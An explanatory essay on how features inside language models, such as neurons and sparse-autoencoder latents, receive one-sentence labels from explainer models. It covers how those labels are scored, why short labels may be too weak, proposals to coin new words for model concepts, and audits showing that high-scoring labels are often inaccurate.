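# The limits of one-sentence descriptions of features in language models

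## How a feature inside a language model gets a one-sentence label

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It works by arithmetic on long lists of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Much of that research produces catalogues of thousands or millions of the quantities a model computes, each with a short label in ordinary language. For example, one label on the *oai_token-act-pair* page of Neuronpedia, a public website that collects them, is "financial terms related to credit ratings". Another language model usually writes these labels from examples of text, and a language model usually grades them too.

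### Neurons and latents

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, splits the surname Ocasio-Cortez into seven of them. For every token, each layer of the model produces an internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Part of each layer is a feed-forward network, and a neuron is one intermediate value inside that network. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, give a definition that comes down to

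$$n_j = f(h \cdot w_j)$$

where $h$ is the state that enters the network, $w_j$ is the list of weights belonging to neuron $j$, and $f$ is a fixed non-linear function. The result, $n_j$, is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron fires when the activation is positive.

Researchers began by labelling neurons and soon ran into trouble, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the model's state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its two halves are an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), cut down to a single layer, they are

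$$u = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,u + b_{dec}$$

Here $a$ is the model's state for one token. The encoder multiplies $a$ by a matrix of learned weights, $W_{enc}$, adds a list of learned offsets, $b_{enc}$, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most of the outputs to zero. This gives a long list, $u$. Each entry of $u$ is a latent, and its value is that latent's activation on the token. The decoder multiplies $u$ by a second matrix, $W_{dec}$, whose columns are the directions in the dictionary, and adds another offset, $b_{dec}$, to produce $\hat{a}$, a reconstruction of $a$. Training makes $\hat{a}$ closer to $a$.

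One SAE examined in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) has 16,384 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. About 160 of them, roughly one in a hundred, are active on a typical token. Neuron outputs and SAE latents are both commonly called "features", and they are labelled in much the same way.

### The pipeline of 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced that procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used GPT-4 as both the explainer, which writes the label, and the scorer, which uses the label to predict activations.

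In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it. The OpenAI team had already found a similar "don't stop" neuron. In its contribution notes, the team credits Leo Gao with discovering the neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

Labeling a feature starts with finding the text that activates it most strongly. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and selected the five excerpts with the highest single activations for each neuron. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), instead gives 50,000 excerpts and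 the top 20. For the "stop" feature, these top-activating examples would be lines like "don't stop now" and "she won't stop talking".

Next, the explainer receives a request for a short explanation, along with the excerpts as a list of tokens and their activations. It might produce "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" or just "the word 'stop'", since both fit every example it was given.

The scorer then receives the label and some fresh excerpts without their activations, and predicts a number for each token. Suppose that one fresh excerpt is "You don't stop at the bus stop", and treat each word as one token. With invented but plausible numbers, the predictions might look like this:

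| | You | don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to compare prediction with fact. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows of numbers,

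$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2 \, \sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted and $y_t$ the real activation on token $t$, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in step, and 0 means that the prediction is no better than chance. The exact label scores 1 here. (Predicting 10 in place of 9 costs nothing, since correlation ignores scale.) The broad label scores 0.65, entirely because of the bus stop. On an excerpt where "stop" occurs only after "don't", the two labels would tie.

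Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test called ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the team replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This takes a lot of compute, and the team found correlation a reasonable substitute. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text contains few firings to predict. The team therefore reported a second set of scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

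The early results were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations scoring 0.8 or more, and that scores got worse in larger models. Even on the easier mixture of excerpts, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found that even the best-scoring labels were far from faithful. These results describe what GPT-4 could do in the spring of 2023 with the raw neurons of a 2019 model. Researchers have since switched to other explainers and mostly label units other than raw neurons.

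### Detection and fuzzing

Simpler tests have also largely replaced simulation for scoring labels. Simulation requires predicting a feature's activation on every token. In EleutherAI's measurements, scoring five excerpts this way took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while a simpler test took under 800. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two simpler tests in common use.

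In detection, the scorer receives the label and a handful of whole excerpts, and marks each excerpt 1 if it matches the label or 0 if it doesn't. Only some of the excerpts activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with 50 activating and 50 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, five to a prompt.

In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the example that Paulo and colleagues put in their prompt, the label concerns the "tight end" position in American football. The scorer should accept an excerpt with brackets around "tight end" and reject one with brackets around "about" and "men". A label can pass detection by naming the general subject of the excerpts but still fail fuzzing because it identifies the wrong words.

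Both tests treat the label as a classifier, a rule that sorts excerpts into two piles, so the ordinary statistics of classifiers apply. Take a detection test with 50 excerpts on which the "stop" feature fires, 30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "won't stop", and 50 on which it does not. Suppose also that ten of the latter contain "stop" in some other use, which is far more than chance would supply. If the scorer applies each label perfectly, the counts are:

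| Label | Active, accepted (true positives) | Active, rejected (false negatives) | Inactive, accepted (false positives) | Inactive, rejected (true negatives) | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

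Precision is the share of excerpts accepted as matching the label on which the feature fires, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives. It falls when the label is too broad. Recall is the share of excerpts on which the feature fires that are accepted as matching the label, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. It falls when the label is too narrow.

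AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, combines both kinds of error into one number. It is the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen active excerpt a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When the scorer can answer only 1 or 0, AUC is the average of recall and specificity (the share of inactive excerpts that the scorer rejects).

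Without the ten stray uses of "stop", the broad label would score 1.00 on every measure in this table, which is why EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

### Who writes the labels now

The survey by Feldhus and Kopf shows that both the explainer models and the features they describe changed quickly. In 2023 the explainer was GPT-4, and it usually described neurons. By 2025 the explainers included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and many of the features came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Researchers still label neurons, but in newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini to explain SAE latents, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* used GPT-4o to explain features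 from crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several layers at once.

Most of these explainers are cheap models, not the best available. Van der Ben and colleagues note that both of theirs rank below their makers' top models. The number of features to label is a good reason to use cheaper models. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

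A latent's label can depend on the choice of explainer. Neuronpedia lists labels from several explainers for the same latents of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. For latent 5461, the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both refer to small and medium-sized businesses. For latent 3553, GPT-4o-mini's label is "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o's is "names of places or locations". At most one of these can be a good description. A label is a hypothesis generated by one model from a few excerpts, and the score used to check it is also unsteady. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which text to sample changed scores more than the design of the SAE did.

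### Why the label is short

Descriptions are short because the instructions to the explainer limit their length. The prompt in *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes "Make your explanation less than 20 words". Van der Ben and colleagues ask for "1-2 sentences" by default, and in one variant for "at most 10 words". None of the steps above requires the description to be a single sentence, and the scorer could work from a paragraph.

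The trend on Neuronpedia is towards even shorter labels. Neuronpedia describes its *np_max-act* prompt as one that "forces concise explanations". A May 2025 revision of OpenAI's original prompt, listed as *np_token-act-pair-logits*, includes instructions for the explainer to be more concise and to drop openings like "phrases related to". One label under *np_max-act-logits*, which imitates the labelling method of the AI company Anthropic, is "Time words". In 2026, the entire label on Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Gemma 2 2B is "explains".

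Labels are probably kept to one sentence more to make the catalogue easy to scan than to save money. In EleutherAI's figures, an explanation took about 963 tokens of input and 30 of output, so a label twice as long would cost little more. A few words are also enough for many features, such as the one labelled "The comma after the phrase 'Once upon a time'" in the crosscoder work.

The restriction applies to content as well as length. The same crosscoder prompt includes the instruction "Do not make lists of possible explanations or activations" and asks for the main pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for "the common pattern across all examples", though they invite the explainer to flag an unclear pattern. An explainer that follows such instructions will not describe a feature as doing one thing in most texts and something else in the rest, even if the excerpts show it plainly.

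In OpenAI's announcement of the work, the first limitation Bills and colleagues listed was that they had looked only for short explanations, while neurons may have complex behaviour that is "impossible to describe succinctly". They suggested that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that humans do not understand or have no words for. In the first case, a short label has room for only some of the concepts. In the second, even a longer label in ordinary language may not help.

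## What it means for a sentence to be too weak to describe a feature

A low score for a label proves little about the feature, because the explainer may have written a poor sentence when a good one existed. The claim that a feature is too complicated for any sentence is much stronger, because it covers all the sentences nobody has tried.

### Features are functions, labels are sets

A feature takes a text $x$ and a token position $t$ and returns a number, $f(x,t)$. A label is cruder. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the audit of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels, Huang and colleagues interpret a label $E$ as a set of strings, $S_E$. For "years between 2000 and 2003" the set contains "2001" and "2002", but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other ways of naming those years. Nobody can test an infinite set, so the team uses a finite collection $Q$, which mixes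 strings that belong to the set with strings that don't, such as "pizza". The label is correct on $Q$ if, for every string $q$ in it,

$$f(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E$$

where $f(q)$ is the feature's highest activation on any token of $q$. A label that passes this test perfectly still leaves open whether the activation is 2 or 20. But if no sentence passes even the yes-or-no test, no sentence will predict the numbers either.

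Suppose now that a competent reader gets a label and some fresh texts, and nothing else. Let $A(E,f)$ be the accuracy of the reader's predictions, and let $\tau$ be the accuracy that the label's users need. The feature is beyond the reach of labels of $n$ words if

$$\max_{|E| \le n} A(E,f) < \tau$$

A sentence is too weak to describe a feature when even the best possible one-sentence label is not good enough. A label's failure counts as a failure of expressiveness only in this case.

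The condition "and nothing else" rules out labels like "texts on which latent 3553 fires." This label picks out exactly the right texts for latent 3553, but only someone who can run the model can use it to tell which texts those are. If such labels counted, every feature would have a perfect short description.

Under this definition, the limit also depends on the reader and the length allowed. A chess player needs only the word "zugzwang", while other people need a sentence, such as "a position in which any move makes things worse". The definition also means that one label's score gives only a lower bound on the best possible score. If a label scores 0.3, the best one scores at least 0.3 and could score much higher.

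### Three explanations for a bad label

An explanation may score poorly because the explainer missed a better sentence, which a person or a stronger model should be able to find without using more words. OpenAI's first results, in 2023, gave evidence of this. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and average scores rose with the explainer's capability. Scores also rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The very low scores of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's neurons are indescribable. A weak scorer can also give a good explanation a low score because it can't use the explanation to predict the neuron's activations.

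The sentence may instead be too short. In that case, accuracy should rise as the description gets longer, and short labels should stay poor however many attempts the explainer makes. The rise in accuracy isn't enough evidence on its own, because a longer description also gives a careless explainer more chances to include the right answer.

Some evidence that length matters comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method uses two copies of a language model. One writes a text about the internal state of the original model at a given token, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. The researchers train the pair together to reduce the error of the reconstruction, and measure success as

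$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the states}}$$

A value of 0 means the rebuilt state is no better than guessing the average state every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The team then rewrote the texts before giving them to the second copy. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the value only a little, but compressing them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot. So the content that the rebuilding depends on does not fit into a few sentences. However, these texts describe a whole internal state, which an SAE would break into many active latents. A whole state presumably needs more words than any one of its parts, and the experiment does not show how many words a single latent needs.

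The remaining possibility is that the feature is a badly chosen unit. Evidence for this would be a different dictionary that accounts for the same model behaviour with features that are easy to label. OpenAI got better scores by training models with different activation functions, which changed the neurons but not the labelling method. Huang and colleagues reached a similar view by swapping a neuron's value on one input for its value on another. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the effect that its label implied. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept carried about 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, so even a well-written sentence about one of them describes only a small part of what produces the effect.

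Once the length, the reader and the required accuracy are fixed, the first two diagnoses can't both be true, because a good enough sentence either exists or doesn't. The third can be true along with either. Suppose a neuron fires on Korean text, on legal citations and on the word "stop", each with its own complicated exceptions. A paragraph might describe it, and an SAE might split it into three latents, each describable in one sentence. The neuron would then be both too complicated for one sentence and a poor unit to describe.

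Finding a good sentence for a feature proves that the explainer missed something. Proving that no good sentence exists is harder, because however many sentences fail, there are always more to try. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible sentence at once.

### Counting the sentences

There is an argument that does cover them all at once. Let a label have up to 20 words, roughly the limit in the crosscoder prompt, and let the vocabulary contain 10,000 words. The number of 20-word sequences is

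$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80} \approx 2^{266}$$

and counting the shorter ones as well adds only about one part in ten thousand. Now test a feature on 300 excerpts and record only whether it fires on each. There are $2^{300}$ possible on/off patterns. A reader who interprets labels consistently gets one pattern from each label, so the labels cover at most $2^{266}$ patterns. The rest have no label. In fact, at most about one pattern in 20 billion has one, and that is generous, since nearly all sequences of 20 words are gibberish.

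Real labels don't have to be exact, and this weakens the argument. Suppose that a label may be wrong on 10% of the excerpts. Each label then covers every pattern that differs from its own in at most 30 places. There are up to $2^{141}$ of these, and $2^{266} \times 2^{141}$ is far more than $2^{300}$. With 300 excerpts, counting no longer proves anything. It works again with a longer test, because the number of patterns grows faster than the number that each label covers. The general condition for $m$ excerpts and an error rate $e$ below one half is

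$$\log_2(\text{number of labels}) + m\,H(e) < m, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

and it gives these approximate thresholds:

| Longest description allowed | Accuracy required | Excerpts needed before some pattern must lack a description |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 100% | 266 |
| 20 words | 90% | 500 |
| 100 words | 100% | 1,330 |
| 100 words | 90% | 2,500 |

A paragraph can describe more than a sentence, but it can also be too weak to describe a feature, as can a computer program of fixed length. The argument applies to finite descriptions in general, so it is not a reason to prefer one format to another.

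The counting argument is also weak for features that rarely fire. If a feature fires on exactly three of the 300 excerpts, only 4,455,100 patterns are possible, and there are more than enough labels to cover them. At the same firing rate, a test would need more than 3,000 excerpts before the patterns outnumbered the labels.

A deeper objection is that learned features are not arbitrary patterns. Almost all of the $2^{300}$ patterns look like coin tosses, and it's hard to see why training would produce a feature like that. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper on what makes an explanation of a neural network good, gives a reason to expect more regular features. As a model learns to generalise, it develops internal structures that compress information about the world. Good explanations also compress, by exploiting regularities in what they explain. A feature that fires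 on "stop" after "don't" reflects a regularity of English, which is why a few words are enough to describe it.

This objection succeeds against the counting argument as a proof about real features. Most patterns have no label, but no trained model need contain a feature with any of those patterns. The objection depends entirely on training, though. The design of an SAE rules out very little. Take one token from each of the 300 excerpts, and suppose that the model's states on these tokens, $a_1$ to $a_{300}$, are linearly independent, as they can be if each state has at least 300 numbers. Then for any pattern whatever, some list of weights $w$ solves

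$$w \cdot a_i = 1 \text{ where the latent should fire}, \qquad w \cdot a_i = -1 \text{ where it should not}$$

An encoder that sets negative values to zero could therefore contain a latent with that exact pattern, so if latents are more orderly in practice, that order comes from training.

A feature that is orderly for a model may also have no short description in English. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write the length of an explanation as $|E|_B$, where $B$ is the background theory that a reader already has, so the same regularity can be short given one background and long given another. The standard philosophical example is Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if someone observed it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Someone who grew up with the word could say "grue" where everyone else would need the whole definition. Eklund, in *AI and Alien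 Languages*, calls such predicates "grue-like" and thinks that some may be too strange for people to learn in practice. A feature might be grue-like too, so that a single direction in the model's state takes a page of conditions to describe in English. Counting can't settle whether such features exist or how common they are.

### Vague, ambiguous and context-dependent words

Huang and colleagues doubt that people or models can interpret ordinary-language labels in one definite way, as we have assumed so far. One label they discuss is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether this includes question marks, because "specifically" could limit the claim to periods or only pick out the most common case. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" also gives a general concept followed by a narrower one, and it is unclear whether the neuron fires on years from other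 decades.

The same label can get different scores depending on whether the scorer takes "specifically" to mean "only" or "especially". Suppose a feature fires only on periods, and a test contains 30 sentences that end in periods and 20 that end in question marks. A scorer that reads the word as "only" gets all 50 right, while one that reads it as "especially" gets the 20 question-mark sentences wrong.

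Huang and colleagues note that explanations "often need their own explanations". More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". One label they quote, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", might mean words that begin with those two letters or words with any of the English negative prefixes, including "un-", "in-" and "non-". Even "between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether the end years count.

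When a sentence is ambiguous, people can ask what the speaker meant, but someone reading a finished label in a catalogue has nobody to ask. Huang and colleagues consider training explainers to write in a restricted, less ambiguous English. But readers would then need special training to interpret it, and it would lose most of the appeal of ordinary language. In that case, they argue, it may be better to use an existing language with exact rules, such as a programming language.

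The best reply, from the same section of the paper, is that vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context also give language its range. The paper cites the linguist Barbara Partee for the idea that people can talk about a complicated world with a fairly small vocabulary because they adjust the meanings of words to the occasion. The word "sarcastic" has no sharp boundary, but a competent reader can use it to sort most remarks, and nobody has an exact rule that sorts them as well. A programming language would remove the doubt about question marks but would make labels like "sarcastic" much harder to write.

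This shows less about expressiveness than it might seem to. "Periods only, not other punctuation" is five words, and "Pizza toppings, but not other Italian food" is seven. If these descriptions are accurate, then good short sentences existed and GPT-4 didn't write them, which is the first diagnosis. Later prompts that tell explainers to avoid "phrases related to" are aimed at the same fault, although an explainer can drop the phrase and remain just as vague.

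A one-sentence description has to be vague only when a precise one would be too long. Some features may fire on only part of what an ordinary word covers, such as some sarcastic remarks but not others, for reasons that take a page to state. Tests can easily miss such cases. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of the test sentences they built, which was sensible for a fair audit, but labels of this kind would fail on the borderline cases.

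### Concepts for which people have no word

OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no words for. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic records for the cause of falling lifespans. It finds a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would be easy enough to name, but it might also not fit any category people have.

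Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could at least approximate a concept they lack with the most similar concepts they have. Most feature labels already do this. Features are also among the milder examples of the strange concepts and languages that philosophers discuss. Eklund distinguishes odd predicates from languages that have no predicates, or no sentences that can be true or false. A feature's concept may be strange, but if one ignores the size of the activation, the feature sorts tokens into two groups, as any ordinary predicate does.

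Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such concepts, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In one of their examples, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players did not have, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that a new word would help prevent a common mistake. OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, and the name makes it easy to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. A coined word would remind them that the resemblance is only partial.

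They answer two objections. The first is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They reply that systems which outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. The second is that existing words are enough, since a longer description can always combine them. They concede that any concept may well have a description in ordinary language, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one", but object that such descriptions are inconvenient. People could manage without the word "house" by describing one every time, but conversation would be slow, and they couldn't form the word "houseboat". If they are right about this, ordinary language can describe nameless concepts, but one-sentence labels are too short to do so.

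To coin a word for a model, the researchers add a token to its vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, until prompts containing the word produce the intended kind of answer. In one trial, they wanted the word to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. They sampled several answers to each question from Gemma, had Gemma score them, and trained the word on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in the new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give one. The researchers found that refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers.

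Cappelen and Dever had already described a difficulty with this sort of plan. Anyone can stipulate that "gloobish" means whatever feature a system picks out when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever call this "too cheap", because it gives people nothing they didn't already have by quoting the system. Similarly, a name for latent 3553 that means only "what latent 3553 responds to" is no more help than the number. People have to acquire the concept itself, and it isn't clear how they would do that from a system that may have no beliefs or intentions of its own. The trained embeddings let Gemma use the new word at once, but a person still has to learn what it means from examples or an English description.

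The grandmasters acquired new concepts, which suggests that teaching can convey a concept when naming it does not. *Position*, Ayonrinde's paper on interpretability as two-way communication, makes teaching its main proposal and calls it "Concept Enrichment". Teaching would change $A(E,f)$ by changing the reader's concepts. The obvious drawback is the effort required. Schut and colleagues taught a few concepts to four exceptional players, while a catalogue of features can have millions of entries.

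Experiments since then have compared coined words with English. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-4B-IT on one new word for each of seven kinds of answer. They then asked the model to list synonyms for each word and to answer a questionnaire about its meaning. A second model condensed the questionnaire answers into a longer description. They tested the synonyms and descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the coined word. The table gives the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples that each one closed.

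| Kind of answer | Coined word | Longer English description | Best single English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single words do badly, but longer descriptions do almost as well as the coined words, which fits the concession that English can express the same meanings at greater length. The longer description did worst on frequent use of "like", though English can ask for that in about five words. The team had produced the training examples by describing each kind of answer to a strong model in English, so an adequate description existed in all seven cases. When the model's own description fell short, the fault lay in the model's explanation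 rather than in English.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared coined words with the English instructions behind the training examples in Mistral 7B. For short answers, the two worked about equally well: the coined word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the coined word 69.2%, which fell to 23.4% when both coined words were used in one prompt. That drop counts against the proposal's promise that people can freely combine coined words, although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations when they trained the words together. There seems to be little reason to coin new words where English already has them.

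The experiments also turned up what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, English words that work as synonyms for models but not for people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the coined word for one-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers too, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. This matters for automatic scoring, because a label could in principle score well with a language model as the reader but mean nothing to a person. It is also unclear when to trust a model's account of a coined word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when these self-descriptions appear.

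Only one of the concepts in these experiments comes close to being nameless. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word to mean answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. That definition fits in a sentence, but like "texts on which latent 3553 fires", it is of little use to a reader without access to the model. The coined word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This is the best result so far for coining words, but the experiment didn't compare the word with a carefully written description. A description that asked for short answers might have achieved some of the same effect, because 63% of the answers that the word produced were also short.

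## What label scores measure and what they miss

A label's score depends on one set of excerpts, so a label can score well and still be wrong about much of what the feature does.

### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested the labels that OpenAI's pipeline had rated most highly. They picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of sentences for each label. The first set tested whether the neuron fires on everything the label covers. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one into a sentence. The second set tested whether the neuron fires only on those things. They searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fits the label. They also checked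 the sentences by hand.

Precision averaged 0.64, so more than a third of the strings that fit a label did not make its neuron fire. Recall averaged 0.50, so the labels missed half of the strings on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the team paired labels with random neurons, so the labels do contain real information.

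The precision figure makes the labels look less accurate than they would be on ordinary text, because the test counts a rare word such as "magenta" as much as a common one. The correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score is more worrying. All 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, but among these labels a higher score did not indicate greater accuracy.

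The team trained a simple classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the label being tested, and F1 rose to 0.73. With 16 neurons chosen at random, F1 reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels added only 0.04.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels can identify the neurons that the model uses for a task. Suppose GPT-2 XL is given "The year after 2023 is" while some of its neurons are set to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should continue with "2001". They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which appear in 27% of all the labels. They ranked neurons by how well a label naming the concept had scored, swapped the values of the top 1%, then 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

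On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did no better than neurons chosen at random, and only the number labels beat chance. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones fire on the concept did far better, so the activations contained information about which neurons mattered that was missing from the labels.

### How the comparison texts decide the result

To explain how such inaccurate labels could score so well, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten excerpts, five top-activating and five random. The top five all contain "2000", and the label is right about them. The mistake can come to light only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts does, the probability of this is

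$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, the test has about a 0.5% chance of revealing the error. With 50 random excerpts, as in a typical detection test, the chance rises to 4.9%, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 excerpts. If the test sentences come from the label, as in the audit, about half of them contain "2001" and precision drops to 0.50.

Even a test that catches the error barely punishes it. Let $R$ be recall and let $q$ be the share of non-activating excerpts that fit the label anyway. If the scorer answers only yes or no, and the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, then accuracy and AUC both equal

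$$\frac{R + (1-q)}{2}$$

When the label "2000 and 2001" is tested against random text, $q$ is 0.001, so the mistake lowers the score by 0.0005 on average. If someone corrects the label to "the year 2000, but not 2001", the extra words might lead the scorer to reject one in a hundred of the excerpts on which the neuron fires. That would lower the score by 0.005, ten times what the correction gained. With random comparison texts, a wrong label can therefore score higher than a right one.

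*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, NeurIPS 2025) addressed this problem by replacing random comparison texts with close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the neuron above, these might be sentences about other years around the turn of the century. If half of them contained "2001", the wrong label would score 0.75, while a correct one could still score 1.

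The close negatives showed that existing labelling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and that leave out the unrelated things a polysemantic feature responds to. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes the fault in the usual detection test as a recall bias. The test rewards a label for covering everything that activates the feature, but hardly penalises it for covering much else.

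Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied the same idea to features that supposedly track reasoning. They used texts that look like reasoning but contain none as counterexamples, and found no genuine reasoning features. A label such as "step-by-step reasoning" could easily pass a test against random web text, because little of that text looks like reasoning.

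How well close negatives test a label depends on how similarity is measured. A sentence can share a subject with the activating texts but lack the one word the label is wrong about. Scores also drop as the negatives get closer, so a 0.8 on one study's close negatives is not comparable to a 0.8 on another's random text.

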